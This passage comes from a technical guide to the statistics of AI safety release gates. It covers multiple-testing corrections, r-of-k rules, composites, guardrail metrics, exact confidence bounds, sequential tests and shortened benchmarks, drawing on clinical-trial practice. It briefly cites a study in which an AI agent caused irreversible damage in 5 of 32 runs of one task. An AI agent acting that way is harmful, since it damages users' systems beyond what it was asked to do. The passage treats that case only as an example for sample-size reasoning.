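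For independent tests, the Dunn–Šidák formula gives an exact correction by setting the level of each test to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k) (Rubin 2024, *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*). With five tests, that level is 1.02% instead of 1%, and the number of items falls from 459 to 457, which is too small a saving to justify assuming independence.

The shares need not be equal. The FDA allows sponsors to give the endpoints different weights if the weights are fixed before the trial, for example 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four endpoints. A developer with two evaluations could give 4% to the one the model is more likely to pass and 1% to the other. The first would need 321 items without a failure and the second 459.

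### Why correlation makes the correction too strict

The Bonferroni bound is exact only if the model never passes two evaluations in the same round of testing. Joint passes make the true probability of passing at least one evaluation smaller than the sum of the individual probabilities, and they are more common when the results are positively correlated. If the five results always agree, the five tests are equivalent to one, so a model at the limit passes an uncorrected gate 5% of the time and a corrected one only 1% of the time.

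Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), of Spotify, measured the effect with simulations in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. Spotify tests product changes by giving them to a random group of users. The simulated change did not affect any of the five metrics it was supposed to improve. Tests at the 5% level found at least one false improvement 22.7% of the time when the metrics were independent and 6.3% when every pair had a correlation of 0.99. A Bonferroni correction reduced these rates to 4.9% and 1.4%.

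Correlation therefore has opposite effects under the two rules. For a model at the limit on all five evaluations, with uncorrected tests, stronger correlation raises the chance of a false pass from almost zero towards 5% under a pass-all rule and lowers it from 23% towards 5% under a pass-any rule.

A developer who knew the correlation could use a less strict correction. Schultzberg and colleagues considered Nyholt's method, which replaces k with an estimate of the number of effectively independent tests. With five success metrics and five others, they found that it helped little unless the correlation was strong. It would not help in the running example, because the five evaluations use separately drawn items. If the grader makes no errors, the results for a fixed model are independent, and the corrected gate passes a model that is at the limit on all five evaluations 4.9% of the time.

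### What a pass establishes

A pass shows that the model meets at least one limit. A model that never leaks private data will pass the example gate every time, even if it helps with every weapons request. The gate's null hypothesis is that the model meets none of the limits, so this pass counts as correct, and no correction for multiple testing will prevent it.

Statisticians disagree about whether a pass also shows which limit the model meets. Rubin argues that it does not. In his example, a researcher looks for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, and finds one only for biology. If the researcher set out to test for a difference in at least one of the three sciences, Rubin says they can conclude only that at least one shows a difference, because the test treats the three as interchangeable. A claim about biology would need its own test, without a correction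 for multiple testing.

*Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests*, a 2021 comparison of both principles, takes the opposite view. It describes being able to make decisions on individual endpoints as an essential advantage of union-intersection tests, whereas an intersection-union test gives only one overall decision.

For use in a gate, the second view is correct about the Bonferroni version, because the correction also covers separate claims about each limit. The FDA therefore accepts an effect on each endpoint that succeeds under the correction. Rubin's objection applies to methods that merge the results into one statistic, which can be significant without identifying any single limit.

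A developer could also use corrected tests in a pass-all gate, so that it keeps some individual claims if the model fails the gate. This lowers the chance of passing by an amount that depends on the number of tests and their correlation. In one scenario from the 2021 simulations, with 20 patients in each of two groups and two endpoints with a correlation of 0.9, the chance of success on both fell from 65% with the ordinary pass-all rule to 60% with corrected tests. At a correlation of 0.09, it fell from 54% to 39%. In a scenario with three endpoints and the same low correlation, the chance of success on all three fell from 48% to 23%.

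### Where pass-any rules enter AI gates

#### Alternative safety arguments

A developer might argue that a model cannot give useful help with a weapon even with its safeguards off, or that it could but the safeguards prevent it. If either argument is enough, the gate follows a pass-any rule. The burn treatment in the FDA's guidance is similar because the investigators do not know in advance which of the two benefits the drug will have.

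Suppose the developer tests both arguments at the 5% level, and the model is exactly at the limit in each test. It passes at least one almost 10% of the time. A Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each test to 2.5%, so passing a test takes 368 items without a failure. The developer can avoid the correction by choosing one argument before testing and relying only on that argument.

#### Several versions of one test

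Testers can put the same dangerous requests in different languages or wordings, or have different graders score the same answers. If the developer may choose which version to report, the gate is pass-any. The FDA warns about the same problem when researchers measure a single outcome at several times, at several doses or in several groups of patients, and success in any one analysis would count.

A correction helps only if the versions are interchangeable. Suppose a model never fails when users ask directly, but fails on 20% of items when they present the request as fiction. It will pass the direct version at any significance level. If users can choose the wording, the developer needs evidence about both versions, and so needs either a pass-all rule or one evaluation with items drawn from all the wordings users would try.

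#### Repeated attempts

If a developer may retest a model after it fails an evaluation, the model needs to pass only one attempt. A model exactly at the limit, tested ten times on fresh items at the 5% level, passes at least once about 40% of the time. With 14 attempts, the chance of at least one pass exceeds 50%.

Retesting mainly helps slightly unsafe models pass. With 299 items and no failures allowed, a model with a 1.5% failure rate has about a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, while a model with a 3% failure rate has only about a 0.1% chance.

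A pass-all gate can be much easier to pass if the developer repeats only the evaluations that the model failed, rather than the whole gate. A model at the limit on all five evaluations has about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing the whole gate in one attempt, and about a 3 in a million chance over ten full attempts. If it retakes only the evaluations it failed, with up to ten attempts at each, its chance is about 1%. A model that is at the limit on one evaluation and never fails the others has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts either way.

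Retesting also has a legitimate use, because a good model can fail by chance. A model with a 0.1% failure rate passes a single evaluation of 299 items only 74% of the time. If the developer plans for two attempts and tests each at the 2.5% level, using 368 items per attempt, the same model passes at least once 91% of the time. A model with a failure rate at the 1% limit still passes less than 5% of the time.

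When the number of attempts isn't fixed in advance, the developer can halve the level each time, to 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on. These levels never add up to more than 5%. The first three attempts would need 368, 437 and 505 items without a failure, so each attempt needs about 69 more items than the one before.

The calculation assumes that every attempt uses new items. If the developer trains the model on the items it failed and then reuses them, a pass shows little about the model's failure rate on other items. Retraining and then testing on new items is a fair test of the new version. But if a developer makes ten slightly different versions, all at the limit, and releases the first one that passes, the chance of releasing a model at the limit is 40%, the same as when testing a single version ten times.

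### Requiring some of the passes

An r-of-k rule requires evidence that the model meets at least r of the k limits. Its null hypothesis is that the model meets fewer than r, which statisticians call a partial conjunction hypothesis. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, credits the method to Benjamini and Heller (2008), who wanted to find places in the brain that are active in at least a given number of mental tasks.

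To apply the rule, testers sort the k p-values from smallest to largest and write p₍ᵣ₎ for the r-th smallest. The Bonferroni form of the partial-conjunction p-value is

(k − r + 1) · p₍ᵣ₎.

The gate passes the model if this is at most α, that is, if at least r evaluations have a p-value of α/(k − r + 1) or less.

The multiplier is k − r + 1 because a model that meets fewer than r limits breaches at least k − r + 1 of them. Any group of k − r + 1 breached limits leaves r − 1 other evaluations. The model needs r sufficiently small p-values to pass the gate, so at least one must come from that group. Each evaluation in the group produces such a p-value with probability at most α/(k − r + 1), so the chance that any of them does is at most α. Wang and Owen (2016), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, use the same reasoning to prove that a wider family of these tests is valid under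 any dependence.

With r = k, the multiplier is 1 and the largest p-value must be at most α, which is the intersection-union test. With r = 1, the multiplier is k and the smallest p-value must be at most α/k, which is the Bonferroni correction.

The table shows the r-of-5 rules for a 1% limit when a model passes an evaluation only if it has no failures. The last column shows the error if the developer forgets the correction and uses 299 items throughout. This error is for the model that is hardest to catch, which never fails on r − 1 evaluations and has a failure rate of exactly 1% on the rest.

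| Passes required out of five | Level of each test | Items per evaluation | Chance of a false pass with only 299 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 459 | 22% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 437 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.67% | 408 | 14% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 368 | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 299 | 5% |

A gate that requires fewer passes needs more items in each evaluation, because it gives a bad model more ways to pass. Passing it also shows less about the model's safety. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a model that helps with every weapons request but never fails on the other four evaluations passes every time. An r-of-k rule is therefore unsuitable when a model must respect every limit.

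Requiring at least r passes is more useful when a developer has several safety arguments and suspects that one may be unsound. Suppose there are three arguments, each sufficient if true, and the gate requires two to succeed at the 2.5% level. If the test of one argument is broken and always gives a pass, the model still has to pass one of the other two. If neither of those arguments holds, the chance of that is at most 5%. Under a pass-any rule, the broken test alone would release the model. Pollanen studies how large r should be when the tests are correlated, which also depends on how common acceptable models are.

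#### An example with five p-values

Suppose each of the five evaluations has 500 items. The model has no failures on weapons or malicious code, one on privacy, one on self-harm and two on deception. For a limit of 1%, the p-value is 0.0066 for no failures, 0.0398 for one and 0.1234 for two.

| Limits to be met (r) | r-th smallest p-value | Multiplier | Combined p-value | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
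| 1 | 0.0066 | 5 | 0.033 | pass |
| 2 | 0.0066 | 4 | 0.026 | pass |
| 3 | 0.0398 | 3 | 0.119 | fail |
| 4 | 0.0398 | 2 | 0.080 | fail |
| 5 | 0.1234 | 1 | 0.123 | fail |

Four of the five p-values are below 0.05, but the evidence supports only the claim that the model meets at least two limits. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) reports the same gap between the two counts in published comparisons of language software. One program for labelling parts of speech differed significantly from a rival in 11 of 23 languages when each language had its own 5% test, but the Bonferroni form supported a difference in at least six.

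Dror and colleagues start at r = 1 and increase r only while the combined p-value is significant. To identify the datasets, they use the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. These thresholds are the same as in the partial-conjunction test. In the example, the Holm procedure identifies weapons and malicious code. Like the Bonferroni correction, it is valid under any dependence.

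A gate with a fixed r can test that r directly instead of starting at 1, and this can change the result. Suppose the model has no failures in five evaluations of 400 items each, so every p-value is 0.018. A pass-all gate passes it, because the largest p-value is below 0.05. A Bonferroni pass-any gate does not, because five times 0.018 is 0.09. The same data support the claim that the model meets all five limits but not the weaker claim that it meets at least one. This happens because the Bonferroni bound allows for the worst possible dependence. Wang and Owen note that a version based on the Simes test avoids the problem, since its combined p-value never falls as r rises, but that version is not valid under every kind of dependence.

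The developer has to choose r before seeing the results, because trying every value and keeping the one that gives a pass would be another pass-any rule.

Very strong results on some evaluations also do not make up for a borderline result on another, which is the right behaviour for a safety gate. Wang and Owen compare two sets of five p-values. In one, three are as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the fourth is 0.049. In the other, the four smallest are all 0.048. The second set counts as slightly stronger evidence that at least four effects are real, because only the fourth p-value and those above it matter. Wang and Owen call this counter-intuitive but defend it, because the three tiny p-values are evidence of large effects but little evidence of a fourth.

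### Averages and composite endpoints

A developer can combine the measurements into a single number and test that, instead of combining decisions. Investigators in clinical trials often do this with a composite endpoint, which counts any of several outcomes, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death, as an event. A single test needs no correction for multiple testing, and the trial can be smaller because the combined event is more common than any of its parts.

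The FDA warns that a composite can hide harm, because a drug that prevents many minor events but causes a few serious ones can still look beneficial overall. The most common component can also account for most of the events. In a trial of the drug losartan for diabetic kidney disease, the composite was a doubling of creatinine in the blood (a sign of failing kidneys), end-stage kidney disease or death. Of patients' first events, 52% were doublings of creatinine and 29% were deaths. That breakdown leaves out any death that followed a doubling, so the FDA advises investigators to analyse each component separately, including later events.

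Composites are less dangerous in a gate with a fixed limit, provided that every item tests every behaviour. Suppose the testers run 299 conversations and record a failure if the model does any of five unsafe things. The combined failure rate is at least as high as the rate of each behaviour in those conversations, so if it is below 1%, each of the five rates is too. The offsetting that worries the FDA arises because a trial compares two groups, so fewer events of one kind can cancel out more of another. But a composite limit of 1% would still be too lenient if the limit for weapons help ought to be 0.1%. Also, few conversations can realistically test for weapons help, privacy leaks and encouragement of self-harm at once.

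Averaging over separate sets of items gives no such protection. If a model fails on 4% of weapons items and never on the other four evaluations, its average failure rate is 0.8%, which is below the limit. With ten evaluations of equal size, it could fail on 8% of weapons items and have the same average.

The running example shows how lenient a test of the average failure rate can be. The testers could pool the five evaluations of 299 items into one of 1,495 and test whether the average is below 1%. They could allow up to eight failures in total, because a model with an average failure rate of exactly 1% has eight or fewer only 3.8% of the time. The table compares this rule with the pass-all gate that allows no failures.

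| True failure rates | Passes the pooled test | Passes the pass-all gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% on every evaluation | 96% | 1.1% |
| 2% on weapons, zero elsewhere | 85% | 0.24% |
| 3% on weapons, zero elsewhere | 46% | 0.01% |

In the first row, the pass-all gate stops almost every model with a failure rate of 0.3%, although such a model is well within all five limits. The pooled test has more power to pass such a model because it checks only the average failure rate, but it also usually releases a model with twice the permitted failure rate on weapons.

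Methods that combine p-values can have the same weakness. Fisher's method multiplies the p-values and rejects the overall null hypothesis if the product is small enough. In Wang and Owen's example, one of five p-values is 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the others lie between 0.4 and 0.7. This counts as stronger evidence under Fisher's method than five p-values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶, although only one of the five effects in the first case has any support. The method also assumes that the p-values are independent. In simulations by Dror and colleagues with 100 datasets, some of them correlated, and no real differences, the count of differences based on Fisher's method was too high 23% of the time. The count based on the Bonferroni form was too high 4.6% of the time, within the intended 5%.

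Applying an average only after a pass-all gate can keep it from hiding a breach. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) does this for models that judge from camera images whether a driver's eyes are open. A model is eligible for comparison only if its installed version reproduces the reference results, runs fast enough, and recognises at least half of the open eyes and half of the closed eyes under every degraded condition. The eligibility score is the product of three values that are each 0 or 1, so a single failure makes it zero. The gate can exclude every model.

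### Spotify's decision rule

Technology companies often judge product changes by an overall evaluation criterion, which may be a weighted sum of several metrics. Schultzberg and colleagues say that designing one takes long research and broad agreement within the company, that the result can be hard to interpret, and that a single criterion may not suit a company with several kinds of business.

Spotify instead combines a pass-any rule with a pass-all rule. Success metrics are those that a change is meant to improve. Guardrail metrics are those that it must not worsen by more than a chosen margin. In its basic form, the rule is to release the change if and only if

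1. at least one success metric shows a significant improvement, and
2. every guardrail metric is significantly better than the worst value the margin allows.

For example, a team might want users to listen to more music without a large drop in podcast listening. Minutes of music would be the success metric, and minutes of podcasts would be the guardrail.

The tests on success metrics need a correction to the Type I error rate. With S success metrics there are S chances of a false improvement, so each test uses level α/S. The guardrail tests need no correction, for the same reason that a pass-all gate needs none, so each uses the full α.

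The guardrail half needs a correction to the Type II error rate instead, because a good change is rejected if it fails any one guardrail. If each of ten independent guardrails has 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. With G guardrails, the change has to meet G + 1 requirements, counting the success metrics together as one. To keep the overall chance of a false rejection at or below β, Schultzberg and colleagues allow each requirement a chance of β/(G + 1). They apply the same power requirement to the success metrics, whose tests would need no power correction if there were no guardrails. With five guardrails and a target of 80% power overall, each test needs 96.7% power.

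| | Success metrics | Guardrail metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | at least one must improve | none may worsen beyond the margin |
| Level of each test | α/S | α |
| Power of each test | 1 − β/(G + 1) | 1 − β/(G + 1) |

The full rule at Spotify also requires that no metric shows a significant deterioration and that no check on the quality of the experiment fails, such as a check that the two groups of users have the intended sizes. These are proof-of-hazard tests. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are weak evidence, but they use the deterioration tests because they need no margin, so people without statistical training can apply them to many metrics.

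The extra tests also help identify margins that are too wide. In a large experiment, a guardrail metric can be significantly worse than before and still significantly within its margin. The company would then release the change under the basic rule but not under the full rule.

Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the full rule with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other tests, at α = 5% and β = 20%. When all metrics were independent and the change improved the success metrics without harming anything, the uncorrected design led to its release only 26% of the time. Dividing α among all ten main tests, as a standard correction would, raised this to 32%. Using both of the right corrections raised it to 86%.

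If all metrics were independent, the uncorrected design released 4.7% of changes that had no effect. This rate was low largely because the guardrails were too weak and blocked two-thirds of harmless changes. When the guardrails were strongly correlated, they blocked fewer changes, and the false-release rate rose to 11.3%. With the corrections, it was 4.5%.

An AI developer could use the same structure for an updated model by requiring an improvement on at least one of five capability benchmarks and a failure rate below the limit on each of five safety evaluations. The benchmark tests would each be run at the 1% level and the safety tests at the 5% level. The chance of a false claim of progress would then be at most 5%, as would the chance of an unsafe release. The developer would need enough test items that a good model is likely to pass all five safety evaluations.

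Schultzberg and colleagues report that teams hesitate to add guardrails because of the sample sizes required. They argue that a team that leaves a metric out of the rule but still looks at it before deciding still runs the risk and no longer controls it.

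## How many items a single evaluation needs

The 299-item test in the running example, which allows no failures, is the shortest that can show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995 items. Both numbers assume that the items are independent and that the grader makes no errors.

### Tests that allow no failures

A model with failure rate p gets through n independent items without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises, so of all the models that breach the limit, the likeliest to pass is one with a failure rate of exactly p₀. The chance of a false pass is at most α if

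(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p₀), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀).

For α = 0.05 and p₀ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

Testers can also fix n and solve for the rate. After n items without a failure, they can conclude with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below 1 − α^(1/n). Because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, the 95% bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 items without a failure, the exact bound is 0.574% and the rule of three gives 0.577%. Under this rule, a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many items.

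The same formula gives the number of runs needed to find a failure. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports an AI agent that caused irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of a single task. If 5/32 is the true rate, an auditor who runs the task once has an 84% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. But the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 5.3% to 32.8%, and at the lower end the auditor would need about 55 runs.

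### Allowing some failures

When a model fails x times in n items, the exact upper bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, p_U. It is the failure rate at which a model would have x or fewer failures with probability α:

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α.

When x = 0, this reduces to the formula for a clean result. For two failures in 50 items, the 95% bound is about 12%.

To design a test that allows c failures, testers replace p_U with p₀ and x with c, then find the smallest n for which the sum is at most α. The table gives the results for a 1% limit at 95% confidence.

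| Failures allowed | Items | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

All four tests pass a model with a 1% failure rate, the limit, just under 5% of the time. They differ in how often they reject models with lower failure rates. If a model's failure rate is 0.1%, the shortest test rejects it about one time in four. The 628-item test rejects it about one time in forty but uses roughly twice as many items.

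Allowing failures helps much less when the model's failure rate is close to the limit. The test needs about 1,940 items, with up to 12 failures allowed, for a model with a failure rate of 0.5% to pass at least 80% of the time.

One failure in a long test can be evidence of safety, even though passing a model that failed once may look lax. Kaur compares a failure rate of p with a rate of p/2. With 520 items, a single failure favours neither rate if p is about 0.27%. If p is larger, it favours p/2, because a model with a failure rate of p would probably have failed more often.

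### Choosing a confidence interval

Many published evaluations use a normal-approximation interval, which is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus a multiple of the standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval has zero width when a model gets every item right or every item wrong. In a safety gate, it would put the failure rate at exactly zero after a single safe answer. With one failure allowed, the one-sided 95% version would require only 265 items instead of 473, and a model at the 1% limit would then pass 26% of the time.

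Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 items, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 items, the 95% interval based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did well, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend both over the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they consider too wide.

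More recent simulations gave similar results for small evaluations. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) studied evaluations of 15 to 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. Bootstrap intervals were almost always overconfident, and Arawjo advises strongly against them below 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

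For a gate, though, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound is safer. An interval can be accurate on average over many possible rates and still be too lenient at a particular limit. With no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 2.71/(n + 2.71), which drops below 1% at 268 items. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% gets through 268 items without a failure 6.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% the gate should allow. A gate that uses the Clopper–Pearson bound never exceeds its 5% level, and here it requires only 31 more items. The Bayesian bound with a uniform prior is almost identical and always requires exactly one item fewer than Clopper–Pearson.

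### How much a clean result should change a tester's mind

A test with a 5% chance of a false pass can still provide only modest evidence, because good models may also find it hard to pass. Kaur measures evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the failure rate is p, divided by its probability if the rate is an acceptable rp. For n items without a failure, the ratio is

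Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

Testers multiply their prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀. Kaur sets r = 0.5 because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. With 520 clean items, the ratio for failure rates of 1% against 0.5% is 0.07, so the odds fall about 14-fold. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the odds fall by only about 23%.

If a model passes all 299 items, the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall only 4.5-fold, because a model with a 0.5% rate would pass them all just 22% of the time. If the alternative is 0.1%, the odds fall 15-fold. The strength of the evidence depends on which lower rate the testers compare with 1%, and Kaur's choice of half the rate is demanding.

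To reduce the odds by a chosen factor, testers solve Λ₀ ≤ τ for n, where τ is one divided by that factor. Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5 are as follows.

| What a clean result achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Holds the chance of a false pass below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
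| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

An upper bound on the failure rate needs no minimum number of items, although a small test gives a high bound.

Kaur derives the required factor as τ = 1/(L · O₀), where releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay and O₀ is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the hundredfold reduction in the last row. That takes 915 items for a rate of 1%, which is feasible, but 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

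Kaur takes 100,000 independent items as the largest feasible benchmark. At that size, a clean result reduces the odds by less than half if the rate in question is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for rates this low, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

#### The audit of eight suites

Kaur also tabulates the chance of a clean result at several failure rates and test sizes.

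| True failure rate | 250 items | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur audits eight public evaluation suites, which range from 250 items (XSTest) to 2,100 (a subset of SafetyBench). AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 items needed for a 1% limit, but none has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% limit.

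The audit uses only the number of items in each suite. Kaur assumed the failure rates, such as 1% for a leading model and 8% for a common type of harm, and applied the same rates to every suite. The results therefore describe what tests of these sizes could show, not how any model performed. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 items are harmless requests that a model should answer, so a failure there is a needless refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. These details do not affect the conclusion that the suites are too small for rare harms, since even the largest has too few items.

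### Comparing two models takes more items

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the old one, which is harder than showing that one model is below a limit. To detect a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ with independent samples, the number of items for each model is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives Kaur's figure of 3,679 items per model, or 7,358 in total. A two-sided test needs 4,670 per model. None of the eight suites reaches 80% power for this comparison. XSTest has 14.9% power, AdvBench 22.6% and the SafetyBench subset 59.3%.

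Comparing 299 with 3,679 exaggerates the difference between the two tasks, because the 299-item test has only 22% power for a model with a failure rate of 0.5%. For 80% power, the single-model test needs about 1,940 items, and the comparison still needs nearly four times as many across both models.

Small differences can be hard to establish even with a very large benchmark. In *evalci*, a software package for analysing evaluations, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, were not significant. Chandrahas had only total scores, and a question-by-question comparison would probably have had more power.

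### Stopping a test early

Testing can be expensive when each item is a long task. Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a ten-point drop in an AI agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, 50 scenarios cost $25,000 to $75,000. A sequential test reduces the average cost by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough.

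Testers cannot do this by recalculating an ordinary 95% bound. Suppose they test 299 items and pass the model if it has no failures. Otherwise they continue to 473 items and allow one failure, then to 628 and allow two. Each test is valid on its own, but a model with a failure rate at the 1% limit has three chances to pass, and passes 9.3% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) makes the same criticism of evaluation methods that keep updating an interval and stop when it becomes narrow enough. Anytime-valid methods keep their guarantee however often testers check the results and whenever they stop.

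#### The sequential probability ratio test

The standard sequential method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT. Testers choose an unacceptable failure rate, such as 1%, and a good one, such as 0.1%. After each item, they divide the probability of the results so far under the good rate by their probability under the unacceptable rate. This ratio starts at 1. A safe answer multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

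The model passes when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the expected value of the ratio never rises from one item to the next, and the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A model passes after 332 items if it has no failures, after 587 with one failure and after 842 with two, because it takes about 254 safe answers to offset each failure.

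A model with a 0.1% failure rate passes at the first opportunity 72% of the time and needs about 446 items on average, 29% fewer than the 628-item test and 42% fewer than the 773-item test. Testers can add a lower threshold to avoid testing a bad model indefinitely. If they reject the model when the ratio drops to 1/20, they reject a model with a 0.1% rate at most 5% of the time. With this threshold, they reject any model that fails twice within the first 179 items.

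Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their SPRT needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when a dangerous capability is absent. In experiments with AI agents, Bhardwaj reports a 78% reduction. But if the limit on the failure rate is 1%, no sequential test at the 5% level can pass a model before 299 clean items. A model at the limit produces n clean items in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, so a rule that passed models sooner would pass this one more than 5% of the time. A sequential test can therefore save items on good models only when compared with a fixed test of more than 299 items.

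#### Stopping on precision

Some early-stopping methods aim for a precise estimate instead of a decision about a limit. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops an evaluation when a Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trial evaluations, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item, the tool saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

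The chosen interval width was 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points either way, which is too coarse to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%. When a model scores below 1% on a task, a rare success could reveal a dangerous capability, so Pilditch's tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. The real interval must then be narrower than one percentage point. The nine evaluations did not test this safeguard, because their lowest score was about 5%. A gate also needs a different stopping rule, based on whether the interval's upper bound is below the limit.

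*CELEUS* reaches its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than earlier methods, and its intervals remain valid whenever testing stops. It draws items from a fixed pool, favours those whose results are hardest to predict, and uses another model's predictions for the rest. A correction for the unequal chances of selection keeps the estimate unbiased.

The interval must also allow for the difference between the pool and the wider population of items. For results scored 0 or 1, this adds √(ln(2/α₂)/(2N)) on each side, where N is the number of items in the whole pool and α₂ is the part of the error allowance reserved for this step. With α₂ = 2.5%, the pool needs about 22,000 items to bring this addition down to one percentage point. The method reduces the amount of grading, but under this formula it would not show that a failure rate is below 1% with a few hundred items.

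#### Stopping when new kinds of failure become rare

A developer who can fix each kind of failure that appears in testing may worry mainly about the kinds that have not appeared. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an anytime-valid upper bound on the probability that the next run produces a new kind of failure. The problem resembles estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species.

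Testers stop when the bound falls below a chosen threshold. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, the bound was tighter than one based on the Good–Turing estimate, even when the Good–Turing bound was not adjusted for repeated checks. But a model can satisfy this stopping rule and still fail often in ways testers have already seen. The rule therefore complements a limit on the total failure rate, and can replace that limit only if the developer's fixes work.

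### Shortened benchmarks

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, can shorten a benchmark much further. Its usual form for safety gives each model an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability P of a safe answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

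The item's information about θ is a²P(1 − P). An adaptive test estimates θ from the answers so far, gives the model the item with the most information at that value, and repeats.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied this to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough to rank ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. The method works because models differ in fairly regular ways, so answers to a few well-chosen items predict answers to many others.

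A good ranking does not put a limit on any model's failure rate. Even if the six items were a random sample, six safe answers would show only that the rate is below 39%. They are not a random sample, so the binomial formulas do not apply. The estimate of θ relies on earlier models' results to show how the items relate to one another.

Selecting items this way also makes rare failures harder to find. If a model is almost certain to answer an item safely, P(1 − P) is close to zero and the adaptive test is unlikely to choose that item. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed short versions of each benchmark, after first discarding items with almost no variation between models. With at most 82 models per benchmark, these were the items on which all the models had behaved alike. A new model with an unusual flaw may fail on exactly those items. A developer could use a shortened benchmark to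 compare versions during training, but would still need the full number of randomly drawn items for the gate.

### Rates too low to measure by counting

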